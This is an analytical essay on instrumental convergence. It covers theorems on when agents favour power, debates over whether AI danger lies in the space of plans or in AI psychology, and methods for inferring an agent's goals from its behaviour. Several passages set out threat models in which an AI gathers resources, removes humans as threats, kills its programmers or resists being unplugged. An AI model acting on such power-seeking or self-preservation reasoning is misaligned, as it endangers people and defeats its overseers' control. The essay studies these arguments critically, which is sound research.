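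Relabelling lets us compare options that lead to different outcomes, but the guarantee becomes weaker. Suppose the first option gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and the second offers a choice between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, the first option's lottery becomes one of the two in the second option, so the second option gives more power by permuted inclusion. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 takes the first option, and one with the opposite preference takes the second, so a random agent is equally likely to take either.

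Permuted interiority restores strict convergence but doesn't guarantee the absolute grade. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One option gives an 80% chance of outcome 2 and a 10% chance of each of the others. A second option gives an 80% chance of outcome 1 and 10% for each of the others, but also lets the agent adjust these probabilities slightly in any direction. A random agent is more likely to take the second option, but an agent that cares only about outcome 2 will still take the first.

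### Whether the result is trivial

Gallow complains that some definitions make the value of power a tautology. Tarsney considers whether this complaint applies to the results about inclusion and interiority. He admits that the proofs are elementary but gives two reasons for thinking the results matter.

Agents will take risks for more power. In the example with three equally probable outcomes, the agent could get 0.5 or 0.55. If reaching the stronger option involved a risk of ending up with 0 instead, the agent would accept any risk below 1/11. More familiar convergent goals also fit the definitions. A destroyed agent can only do nothing. If it could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival offers at least as much power by inclusion, just as free information does. All-purpose resources such as money and energy might give an agent more power by interiority, although Tarsney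 thinks this takes more idealisation.

The main difficulty is that inclusion and interiority rarely hold. Tarsney acknowledges that most choices close off some possibilities while opening others. He compares his results to Good's theorem, which is instructive even though information is almost never free. The comparison is fair, but we have to examine each choice to see how far it is from meeting the two conditions. If the chess robot has to miss tonight's game to build a second power supply, it gains more games later but loses one outcome it could have had, so inclusion no longer holds.

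In Gallow's grand worlds, inclusion never holds between different acts, because each act leads only to outcomes that no other act could produce. Interiority and permuted interiority fail too, since they require an option to offer some chance of every outcome. Permuted inclusion is the only one of the four relations left, and it guarantees no more than weak convergence. A random agent may still be more likely to choose one option, as when Sia waits for a better prize, but Tarsney's propositions don't guarantee it.

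Tarsney partly anticipates this when he discusses agents with preferences about their own actions. He thinks no goal could be absolutely convergent for such agents, since an agent might be strongly averse to any particular act. But if we know nothing about their preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. He therefore thinks weak and strict convergence might still hold, but he does not settle the question.

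### Two options that power cannot rank

All four relations leave some options unranked. Tarsney proves that no ranking of *every* pair of options can be convergent, even if we require only that a random agent be more likely to choose the higher-ranked option and equally likely to choose either when they are tied. His example works for any number of outcomes. With three, the first option lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving the others with 1/5 each.

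| Utilities of the three outcomes | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that is easy to please, with utilities 1, 1 and 0, mainly needs to avoid the one bad outcome, so it rules that out. An agent that is hard to please, with utilities 1, 0 and 0, does better by making its one good outcome more probable. We can infer from symmetry that each outcome is equally likely to be the one whose utility differs from the other two, but not whether the agent is easy or hard to please.

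A regular distribution cannot produce only one of these patterns, but it can come as close to doing so as we like. Some permitted distributions therefore make a random agent almost certain to rule an outcome out, while others make it almost certain to raise one. Whichever option we rank higher, most agents choose the other under some permitted distribution.

We can still invent a number that ranks the options. For example, we could find the highest probability the agent can give each set of outcomes and average the results. The average is about 0.69 for ruling out an outcome and 0.65 for raising the probability of one. But an agent with utilities 1, 0 and 0 chooses to raise an outcome's probability, so we can't use this number to predict what an agent with unknown goals will do.

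More information about the goals can settle the question. The agent should rule out its worst outcome whenever its middle outcome is more than a third of the way from the worst to the best. If the utilities are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the probability of this is 2/3. If the agent cares only about which outcome it gets, Gallow's symmetry and independence conditions also favour ruling out, or at least never favour raising, because they make the middle value as likely to be near the best as near the worst. Both calculations use assumptions about goals that Tarsney avoids because ignorance alone doesn't justify them.

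### The attraction of near-absolute power

Incompleteness matters less when an agent has a chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation can have a higher expected utility, whatever the agent wants. Absolute power may be impossible, but Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes gradually.

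The risk an agent would accept to gain power depends on how well it expects to do without it. Suppose the agent's best outcome has a utility of 1 and its worst has a utility of 0. If its bid for power succeeded, it could bring about any outcome with a probability of at least 0.99. If the bid failed, it would get its worst outcome. An agent that could otherwise expect a utility of 0.6 would try if the chance of failure was below about 39%, while one that could otherwise expect 0.95 would try only if the chance was below about 4%.

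Tarsney thinks we will learn much less from convergence about agents in a world with many competing powers, like ours. Even the most powerful agents there can't hope for absolute control, and pursuing power carries great risks and may rule out a quiet private life. He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If a group of friends all want the same pizza, and each would agree to any toppings another suggested, each has absolute power over the order. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, he expects power to be at least partly competitive, but he leaves it to others to prove when it is.

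### Two readings of the same theorems

Gallow specifies that the probabilities are Sia's, and since he assumes that she is rational, his theorems are about what she would choose. Tarsney takes the probabilities on his chance branches as given. His agents choose by these probabilities, so his theorems predict behaviour only if the probabilities are the agent's credences. But the proofs don't require this. If we put the environment's chances on the branches instead, the same proofs show which options would serve most goals.

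The two readings can give opposite results. Suppose a robot faces two rooms and three possible outcomes. In the left-hand room, a control panel lets it choose any outcome. In the right-hand room, a fair draw selects one of the three. Judged by the chances of each outcome, the left-hand room gives more power by interiority, so a random utility function favours it with probability 1.

Now suppose the robot has a credence of 0.4 that the panel is on the left and 0.6 that it is on the right. Let *M* be the utility of its best outcome and *m* the average utility of all three. Going left has an expected utility of 0.4*M* + 0.6*m*, and going right has 0.6*M* + 0.4*m*. Going right is better whenever *M* is greater than *m*, which it is unless the robot values all three outcomes equally. So a random robot chooses the right-hand room with probability 1.

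The proposition about interiority is correct whether the branches are assigned chances or credences. It shows that robots with almost any goal have an interest in going left when the branches are assigned chances, and that they will go right when the branches are assigned credences. As at the junction, the first conclusion leads to the second only if the robots' credences are accurate enough.

Changing the reading can also remove a bias. In the example with two visible prizes and an envelope that might contain any of a hundred others, Sia takes the envelope with a probability of 25.2%. But the envelope is already sealed with one particular prize inside. Going by the objective chances, it leads to a single result, as each visible prize does, so it is the best choice for a third of her possible desires. She is less likely to take it only because she doesn't know what is inside.

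## Whether convergence lies in the world or in how agents choose

Some people think convergence is only about which options would serve most goals, not which options agents will choose. Zack Davis, who writes about AI and rationality, said in a group discussion that instrumental convergence is a fact about reality, specifically the space of possible plans, and not about "AI psychology". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and first author on the POWER theorems, disagrees. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, he argues that we can't predict what an AI system will do from the available plans alone, because something has to select one of them.

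### Paperclips from a time machine

An earlier version of Davis's claim appears in a 2021 online conversation between the AI safety researchers Ngo and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky describes a malfunctioning time machine that has no mind, beliefs or desires but outputs whatever will in fact lead to more paperclips later. If building nanomachines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, the machine outputs instructions for building them. He concludes that the danger is "in the territory itself", because it is a fact about reality that these nanomachines would lead to more paperclips.

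That fact doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, but we can use it to predict the time machine's outputs only because Yudkowsky has stipulated that the machine always outputs what works. A device with random outputs would do something else, even though the facts were the same. He also accepts that a superintelligence would be less powerful than the time machine, which could pick winning lottery tickets. The time machine's outputs match the outcome definition of interest, whereas a real agent can at best act on the chances it can discover.

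To apply the example to real agents, Yudkowsky assumes they are very competent. If we can see how a superintelligence could get some number of paperclips, he expects it to get at least that many, because it won't miss a strategy we can see. This is reasonable if the agent knows everything relevant that we know. But we can infer only the minimum number of paperclips this way, not how the agent will make them, since it may have found a better strategy than ours.

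Ngo asks why a strong search for plans couldn't have blind spots, or rules that forbid some acts regardless of their results. He also asks why training should produce general superintelligences more often than other agents that score well. Yudkowsky answers that hard problems contain many subproblems, and that a search will often find general patterns that solve all of them before it finds a separate solution to each. He may be right, but his claim is about what searches tend to find, and facts about the space of plans don't establish it.

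### A random plan that works

Rob Bensinger developed the claim about plans in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He considers a plan drawn at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with each plan's probability depending on its length. All we know about the plan is that carrying it out would achieve something extremely ambitious, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (simulating a human brain on a computer). Bensinger thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

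Bensinger says that the danger is "in the task itself", although he allows that a small minority of successful plans would be safe. One reason is that succeeding at a very hard task usually requires knowledge and technology that would also be enough to do many other dangerous things. Another is that a plan is more likely to work if it includes gathering as many resources as possible and removing threats. People's bodies and the food, water and air they need are resources, and people are also a threat because they could build a rival AI.

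The size of this minority depends on how we weight the plans. Suppose a plan's weight halves with each extra character, and the only plans that work are one safe plan of 100 characters and 1,000 lethal plans of 110 characters. If we count every working plan equally, 99.9% of them are lethal. If we weight them by length, each lethal plan has 1/1,024 of the safe plan's weight, so a working plan drawn at random according to these weights is lethal about 49% of the time.

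In the online discussion of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a commenter doubts that most plans would be lethal if we required only that they succeed. The commenter guesses that Bensinger thinks lethal plans are more likely to succeed, so more small variations on them also succeed. For example, if 100 out of 1,000 variations on a lethal plan work, but only 10 out of 1,000 variations on an equally long safe plan do, a random working variation is lethal ten times out of eleven. To use this argument, we would need some idea of the proportions for real plans.

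### Counting goals and counting plans

Turner points out that Bensinger's claim differs from Bostrom's. He uses *instrumental convergence* for the claim that most goals an AI might have incentivise similar actions, such as seeking power. He introduces the name *success-conditioned convergence* for the claim that most plans that achieve a hard goal involve dangerous behaviour.

An action can be part of most successful ways to reach a goal without being the best choice for most goals, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose ten routes lead to an island, and nine of them cross a fragile bridge that collapses after one crossing. The tenth is a ferry, which is faster and cheaper. Most successful routes destroy the bridge, but whatever travellers want on the island, they will usually do better to take the ferry. Now suppose instead that nine of the routes are slow ferries and the only quick one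 crosses the bridge. Most successful routes leave the bridge standing, but for most goals it is better to cross it.

Turner argues that both kinds of convergence depend on an AI's "psychology", by which he means anything that affects how it computes its next action, including its goals, heuristics and methods of optimisation. For example, an AI that is averse to lying will settle on a different plan from one that hates people. A claim about most successful plans needs a probability distribution over those plans. In Turner's view, choosing a distribution means assuming something about how AI systems produce plans, whether we weight the plans equally or by length.

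There is an exception when every successful plan includes the same means. If all the routes to the island crossed the bridge, we could infer that anyone who arrived had crossed it, without knowing how travellers choose. Turner recognises a case like this, the goal of torturing everyone forever, which has no safe way to succeed. But Bensinger claims only that the vast majority of successful plans are dangerous, so he needs a distribution over plans.

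Turner calls this assumption hidden, which is a little unfair, because Bensinger's argument about real systems includes an explicit premise about selection. He argues separately that machine learning is on track to produce things more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of "a civilization of human von Neumanns" (people as brilliant as the mathematician John von Neumann), though he concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. Turner's criticism applies better to the slogan that the danger is in the task itself, because the slogan omits this premise.

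### The price of a safe plan

Turner illustrates his own view by imagining himself in the middle of a hallway with only a few minutes to spend. A one-way door at one end leads to baskets of bananas, and one at the other end leads to crates of apples. He can enter either room or stay where he is, but no plan will let him eat both fruits in the next minute. The building limits him to these options whatever he wants or thinks, and he says that his psychology determines which one he takes.

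"Psychology" here covers both goals and beliefs. If Turner prefers apples but someone has swapped the signs, he will walk to the banana room, even though going to the apple room is still in his interest.

Turner divides the work between the world and the agent in a similar way when he discusses the *alignment tax*, which is what safety costs in probability of success:

tax = (highest probability of success of any plan) − (highest probability of success of any safe plan).

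An agent that cares only about success chooses the plan that maximises the first probability, while an agent with a correct safety constraint maximises the second. Turner says the size of the tax is a fact about reality, but whether an AI will accept it is a fact about the AI's psychology. If the tax is zero, any danger comes from the agent's psychology. If safe plans exist but are less likely to work, the outcome depends on both the tax and the agent's psychology.

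Suppose a bold plan has a 0.9 chance of success but will certainly injure bystanders, and the best safe plan has a 0.6 chance. The tax is the difference between these chances, 0.3. Success has a utility of 1. One kind of agent doesn't care about bystanders, while another loses 0.5 units of utility if they are injured.

| Agent | Value of the bold plan, given the facts | Value of the safe plan, given the facts | Plan it chooses |
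|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, with accurate beliefs | 0.9 | 0.6 | Bold |
| Indifferent, but thinks the bold plan has a 0.5 chance of success | 0.9 | 0.6 | Safe |
| Caring, with accurate beliefs | 0.4 | 0.6 | Safe |
| Caring, but thinks the bold plan will injure nobody | 0.4 | 0.6 | Bold |

The two indifferent agents have the same interests but behave differently, and so do the two caring agents. An agent's goals and the facts determine whether paying the tax would serve it. To predict whether the agent will pay, we also need to know its beliefs, and perhaps how it searches for plans, since an agent that never thinks of the bold plan won't choose it.

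Davis and Turner therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. If nanomachines would lead to more paperclips, an agent has a reason to build them only if it wants paperclips or something paperclips would help it get, so Davis's account depends on goals as well as plans. Arbital's description of convergence as a "logical property of the larger design space of possible agents" already includes the agents' goals. Arbital also denies that convergence predicts what will happen in any particular laboratory.

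On one reading, Davis is also right to reject an appeal to psychology. A means can be useful to an agent that has no separate urge to pursue it, as with Bostrom's tax return. Turner can accept this, because he doesn't claim that convergence requires such an urge.

But Turner's own definition relies on the word "incentivise", which is ambiguous in the way Gallow warned about. If it means only that an action would serve most goals better, we need to decide how to count goals, but we don't need to know how any agent makes decisions. Turner uses the theorems about retargetable decision procedures to support his claim that convergence depends on psychology. These theorems are about what systems do, so they support his claim only if "incentivise" means that systems with most goals will tend to take the action.

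### Gas that stays on both sides

Turner shows that other distributions over plans are possible, but this may be a weak objection. A commenter on *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* gives an example from physics. Two equal containers of gas are connected by an opening with a sliding door. When you close the door, you won't find more than 55% of the particles on the left, because extremely few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. This is a good explanation even though it leaves out how you close the door, and in principle you could install devices that track the particles and move the door rapidly to let them through in only one direction.

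Uneven arrangements quickly become rare as the number of particles grows. With 100 particles, each equally likely to be on either side, more than 55 will be on the left about 14% of the time. With 10,000 particles, the chance of more than 5,500 being on the left is less than one in 10²³, and a real container holds far more particles than that.

If plans were like gas, the fact that most successful plans are lethal could explain a catastrophe without any details about the AI that caused it. The commenter thinks the comparison might hold but doesn't claim that it does. If it does, replying that an AI *could* favour safe plans is as weak as replying that someone could install devices to track the gas particles.

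The analogy works only if lethal plans outweigh safe ones by far more than any realistic selection process could reverse. Suppose the ratio of lethal to safe plans is 10²³ to 1, and training favours safe plans by a factor of a million. Lethal plans would still outweigh safe ones by 10¹⁷ to 1. But if the initial ratio were only 1,000 to 1, the same training would make safe plans outweigh lethal ones by 1,000 to 1. Bensinger's argument gives reasons to expect most plans to be lethal, but no estimate of how large that majority is.

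We would also need a reason to trust the way we count plans. Physicists give equal weight to every arrangement of an ordinary gas with the same energy, and this rule accurately predicts pressure and temperature. No way of weighting plans for whole-brain emulation has a comparable record of success.

The analogy also requires that selection happen with little regard for safety, just as someone closes an ordinary door without regard for where the particles are. But developers do care about safety, and they reward some behaviour and penalise other behaviour, so they are trying to build something like the particle-tracking device. Bensinger expects them to fail, partly because they can only train on behaviour that is a proxy for what they want.

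In the discussion of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, the researcher Quintin Pope objects that we can describe *any* training process as random sampling from some distribution, so the description gives us no reason to expect disaster. We would need to know which distribution training produces and how it differs from the one human learning produces. Pope adds that training on human data gives networks at least some human-like tendencies in how they learn. Another commenter replies that networks lack many features of human biology and culture, so their plans will differ from ours much more than any two people's plans differ.

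Bensinger doesn't think that imitating people makes a system much like them. A program can model clouds without being a cloud, and he expects most successful ways of imitating humans to involve a complicated and alien process. So successful imitation doesn't guarantee human-like plans. But the strength of the gas analogy depends largely on how often training on human data produces such plans, and his argument doesn't establish that.

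Turner thinks someone could reasonably make a weaker claim, that optimising hard for success might by default produce systems that select dangerous plans, in large part because so many of the available plans are unsafe. He doesn't endorse this conjecture, but it has the form the argument needs. It uses a fact about plans to help explain behaviour, with a particular kind of optimisation connecting the two.

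### Necessity in beds and houses

Another proposal traces instrumental goals to the kind of thing an AI system is. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, starts from Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak grows and reproduces because of its own nature, while a bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use it for that purpose. Fourie argues that AI systems are complicated artefacts whose ends likewise come from outside, through design, training and use.

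Once someone has imposed an end, some things become necessary for achieving it. If there is to be a house, for example, there must be bricks and beams in a suitable arrangement. Aristotle called this *hypothetical necessity* because it holds only given an end. Fourie uses it to explain instrumental goals. If training rewards long-term planning and a system then operates where resources are scarce, acquiring resources may become necessary for its end even though no designer asked for this.

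Fourie separates such cases from accidents. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to the market to buy vegetables and happens to meet a debtor, who repays him. Similarly, training data, users' requests and infrastructure can combine to produce behaviour that looks like the pursuit of an instrumental goal but that the system's end didn't require. An observer could mistake one for the other. If the chess robot's cable gets stuck in the socket, the robot will be harder to unplug, but it may have done nothing to protect itself.

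The account does less to explain why a system would pursue what its end requires. A means is hypothetically necessary if the end can't be achieved without it, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone will achieve the end. A house needs a roof, but a careless builder may still leave one off. If a means is necessary, every successful plan includes it, which makes hypothetical necessity the extreme case of Turner's success-conditioned convergence. We can therefore infer that a system used the means if we know it succeeded, but not if we know only that it has the end.

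An end that people impose on an artefact also need not be a goal the artefact pursues. A bed with a broken leg still has the function of supporting a sleeper, but it doesn't try to repair itself. Fourie notes that training, deployment, institutions and users may impose different ends on the same AI system. We would have to show that the system pursues one of these ends before treating what that end requires as an instrumental goal of the system.

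"Necessary" is also too strong for most items on Bostrom's list. Someone can build a hospital with concrete instead of bricks, and a copy of the chess robot could win its games after the original shut down. Convergence requires only that a means be better than the alternatives for most goals. This condition is easier to meet than necessity, but it depends more on what the alternatives are.

Fourie says that what a system needs depends on its environment and time horizon as well as its end. The system's constitution therefore does not determine its needs. If two identical chess robots have the goal of playing all week and one has a spare battery, only the robot without a spare needs the socket. This agrees with the view that goals and facts determine interests.

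It also weakens Fourie's conclusion that we should manage instrumental goals because, unlike software bugs, they can't be eliminated. That conclusion follows only if the final goal, the planning horizon and the environment stay fixed, and Fourie suggests shortening the planning horizon. A robot whose only goal is to win tonight's game has no need to guard the socket tomorrow.

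## Telling an agent's goals from its beliefs

In the examples so far, we knew what each agent wanted and only its beliefs were in doubt, but an observer may know neither. Suppose the robot at the junction turns left. It may prefer a room on the right but mistakenly think the corridor is blocked, or it may know the corridor is open and prefer the room on the left. It has an objective interest in turning right in the first case but not in the second. So unless something settles which description is correct, it is also unsettled whether turning right is in the robot's interest.

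If we show the robot a photograph of the open corridor and it then turns right, it had probably been mistaken about the corridor. But it isn't obvious that more observations can always separate an agent's goals from its beliefs.

### Deriving utilities and credences from preferences

A *representation theorem* shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can describe the agent as maximising expected utility. In L. J. Savage's version, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. The agent prefers act *f* to act *g* if and only if

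Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)) > Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*g*(*s*)),

where *p* gives its credences in the states and *u* its utilities for the outcomes. Savage proved that only one *p* fits the preferences, and that *u* is fixed except for its zero point and unit.

This suggests that we can measure credences with bets. If the robot prefers a bet that wins a battery when the corridor is blocked to one that wins the same battery when it is open, it seems to think the corridor is more likely to be blocked. But this works only if the battery is worth the same to the robot in both states. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) explains why Savage's axioms don't guarantee that. If we replace the credences *p* with other credences *q* and multiply the utilities in each state *s* by *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*), the products of credence and utility stay the same, and so do all the preferences.

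| Description | Credence in open | Battery's utility if open | Credence in blocked | Battery's utility if blocked | Value of betting on open | Value of betting on blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same utility in both states | 0.4 | 10 | 0.6 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Utility depends on the state | 0.8 | 5 | 0.2 | 30 | 4 | 6 |

Savage included axioms meant to rule out such state-dependent utilities. The axioms require the robot to rank outcomes the same way in every state, which it does here because a battery is better than nothing in both, but they allow the battery to matter more in one state than in the other. Baccelli points out that we could even describe all agents who satisfy the axioms as having the same credences, although they behave differently.

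Savage's uniqueness result therefore depends on what we count as a constant outcome, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane note in *State-Dependent Utilities*. For example, suppose a euro will be worth either one dollar or two dollars tomorrow, and a trader is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first case and winning a dollar in the second. If we treat a dollar as the constant prize, the trader's credence in each case is 1/2. If we treat a euro as the constant prize, the trader seems to value winning it in the second case twice as much as in the first, so we get credences of 1/3 for the first case and 2/3 for the second.

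The rescaling is less of a problem for identifying an agent's interests than for identifying its credences. Baccelli observes that choices leave an agent's beliefs essentially unidentified but largely identify its desires, since the rescaling never changes how the agent ranks outcomes within a state. If the corridor is in fact open, we only need to know which outcome the robot prefers when it is open, and that preference is the same in both descriptions.

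They can disagree when the relevant facts are chances. Suppose it is not yet settled whether the corridor will be open or blocked, and each has a chance of one half. If the battery's utility is 10 in both states, either bet serves the robot equally well. If its utility is 5 when the corridor is open and 30 when it is blocked, betting on blocked is worth 15 and betting on open is worth only 2.5.

There is also an exception for states to which the agent assigns a credence of 0. Baccelli shows that this has the same effect on choices as assigning a positive credence to a state where every outcome is equally good. So if the robot is certain that the corridor is blocked, we can't learn from its choices what it would value if the corridor were open, unless we assume that its utilities don't depend on the state. This is awkward because agents that are certain of something false were supposed to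 be clear examples of agents with unknown interests.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a different framework, in which an agent ranks propositions by how much it would welcome the news that they are true. The propositions can be about the weather, the corridor or the agent's own acts. Write P for credence and D for desirability, which is the expected utility given that a proposition is true. We can then replace them with

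P′ = P × (*c*D + *d*) and D′ = (*a*D + *b*)/(*c*D + *d*),

provided that *ad* − *bc* and *c*D + *d* are always positive and the new credences still add up to 1. The ranking of propositions stays the same.

Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.5 that the corridor is open, with a desirability of 1, and a credence of 0.5 that it is blocked, with a desirability of −1. With *a* = *d* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.5, the credences become 0.75 and 0.25, and the desirabilities become 2/3 and −2. The robot seems more optimistic, but it also seems to mind a blocked corridor more. The credences are unique only if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit.

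Again, the robot's interests stay the same if the facts determine a single outcome, since D′ always increases with D. They may change if the outcome depends on chance. Suppose an act has a 0.6 chance of an outcome with desirability 1 and a 0.4 chance of one with desirability −1, and the alternative has desirability 0. Under D the act is worth 0.2, so it is in the robot's interest. Under D′ it is worth 0.6 × 2/3 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.4, so it isn't.

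These preferences don't always settle even which of two propositions the agent thinks is more likely, as Steele and Stefánsson (2020) explain in *Notes to Decision Theory*. On the infinite domain that Bolker's theorem uses, two probability functions that rank propositions in the same order of likelihood are the same function. The preferences are compatible with several functions, so those functions must rank some propositions differently.

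One response is to stop trying to derive beliefs from preferences alone. Joyce (1999) thinks it is wrong-headed to reduce the laws of rational belief in this way. We can also treat a preference as a kind of judgement that *explains* an agent's choices, rather than as just a pattern of choice. According to the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists do so. On this view, the robot may really have a credence of 0.4, stored in its map of the building, even though a different credence would account for its choices equally well. The theorems then limit only what we can learn about the robot from its choices.

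Some agents may have incomplete preferences. Many philosophers think a rational agent needn't compare every pair of options, as long as it could fill the gaps coherently. An agent with gaps has several possible utility functions, so an act is clearly in its interest only if it is best according to all of them.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

The representation theorems assume that the agent is rational, and without this assumption the problem is much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a *reward function*, which represents what it wants, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and irrationality. They suppose that we know the policy perfectly and ask which reward function the agent has.

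Any reward function fits an agent's observed policy, because we can always pair it with a planner that produces that policy whatever the agent wants. An assistant that tried to help the agent would therefore have no safe course. Whatever the assistant did, its loss would be at least half of the largest possible under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

Scientists usually choose among theories that fit the data by preferring simple ones, so it is natural to try this here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. They then give three absurd descriptions that are nearly as simple as any that fit:

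- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
- The agent wants only to do exactly what it does, and always picks the act with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent wants only to avoid doing what it does, and always picks the act with the lowest immediate reward.

The absurd descriptions are simple too. Suppose the shortest description that fits takes a million bits. We can run it to get the agent's policy, then add perhaps a hundred bits of instructions to build any one of the absurd descriptions from that policy. Each one therefore takes at most about 1,000,100 bits. This assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language that gives any chosen description a very short code.

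We can also reverse both an agent's goal and how well it pursues that goal, and still describe the same behavior. A chess robot that wants to win and plays well makes the same moves as one that wants to lose and always picks the worst move for losing. The two descriptions differ in length by only a few symbols, so simplicity hardly distinguishes them. But almost anything that would serve one of these goals would harm the other.

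Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the description most people would accept is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify how strong each human bias is. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and the same person may change their mind when someone presents the case differently. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need *normative assumptions* (about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational), which we can't get from observation alone.

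The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. Human behaviour is very complex, so the sensible description could be very complex too and still be the simplest way to generate it. Critics also object that a similar argument would undermine physics. We could describe the history of the universe as an empty starting point plus a law listing everything that happens, yet nobody thinks this prevents physicists from finding the real laws. A defender can answer that physicists mainly want to predict events, which is like finding the policy, and the policy isn't in dispute. But physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, and for this they need to separate the laws from the starting conditions.

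Preferring the simpler explanation seems to help in some cases. Suppose a man says he wants to help the poor, but he gives little, always in public, and to ineffective charities. We can explain this with a desire to help and a long list of biases, or more simply with a desire to look generous. Whether a private tip about a better charity would serve him depends on which explanation is true. But even if simplicity is a good guide here, we can't use it to determine whether a chess robot is trying to win or to lose.

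To tell an agent's goals from its beliefs, we have to assume that it is competent enough to usually achieve its goals better than it would by acting at random. This is a modest assumption that we make about other people all the time. It rules out the robot that wants to lose, but not every strange description, and each further assumption still leaves some that are only slightly less strange. People's own reports help too, but reports are also behaviour, and we can use them only if we assume that people mostly mean what they say.

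Defenders of convergence need the same assumption of competence. Staying switched on serves the chess robot if it wants to win and picks moves that win. A robot that wants to lose also has to play, but if it will go on picking moves that win, it would be better off unplugged.

### When it helps to describe something as an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approaches goals through prediction. We take the *physical stance* when we predict a system from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. We take the *intentional stance* when we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will act on its beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates the difference with examples from Dennett. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't help, because we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline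 case, since "it turns on the heating when the room is cold" and "it tries to keep the room warm" are about equally simple. For a network that plays go, "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its internal settings.

Orseau and colleagues turn this into a calculation. They compare two sets of hypotheses about a system. A *device* follows a rule that maps its inputs directly to outputs, while an *agent* chooses actions that help to achieve a goal, with some errors. Let M_a be the weighted average probability that the agent hypotheses give to the observed behaviour, and M_d the same for the device hypotheses. If an observer initially thinks agents and devices are equally likely, then

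P(agent | behaviour) = M_a/(M_a + M_d).

They tested this with a triangle moving around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, each move depends on the triangle's last move and what is in front of it. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons.

| Behaviour | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
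| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The results depend on which goals the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that we might say the wall-follower wants to avoid walls, but that goal wasn't among the four the observer considered. Another triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. It looked like a device when the agent hypotheses allowed only one goal, but like an agent when they allowed the goal to change.

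The method also assumes a given boundary between the system and its environment and, in these experiments, that an agent knows the layout of the grid. If a triangle went the long way around because it wrongly thought a passage was blocked, the calculation would treat the detour as a series of errors or as evidence of another goal. Orseau and colleagues' general framework allows an agent to be uncertain about its environment and learn. But if an observer lets both the beliefs and the goals vary, different combinations can explain the same behavior, as with the robot that turned left.

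Other definitions are even less informative about goals. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) counts bacteria and all other living organisms as agents but doesn't restrict which goals an agent can have, so we could know that a bacterium is an agent in this sense without knowing what would benefit it.

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. This lets them use experiments, instead of passive observation, to work out which parts of a causal influence diagram represent decisions and utilities. With the robot, we could swap the rooms at the ends of the two passages and let it find out. If it now takes the other turning, it was heading for a particular room. If it still turns left, it may just have a habit of doing so.

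The robot has to be able to find out about the swap, through its senses or further training. Otherwise even a robot with a clear goal would keep turning left. This requirement lets us correct the robot's beliefs and see what it then pursues. But the experimenter still has to choose which variables to change and measure. More recent measures treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree instead of sorting systems into agents and non-agents. They measure how much better we can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it pursues some utility function than by guessing at random. They also need a list of variables, plus a list of candidate utility functions.

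None of these approaches picks out a single goal without assumptions, but we often don't need to know the exact goal. If the evidence leaves ten candidate goals and turning right would serve all of them, turning right is in the robot's interest whichever it has. If turning right would serve nine, we can still be fairly confident that it is in the robot's interest, provided the candidates are about equally plausible. This is why convergence claims are useful. The thermostat is a harder case because it is unclear whether it has any goal. On the intentional stance it has an interest in a clean sensor, while on the physical stance a dirty sensor just makes it switch on at the wrong temperature.

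### Agents that are wrong about what they want

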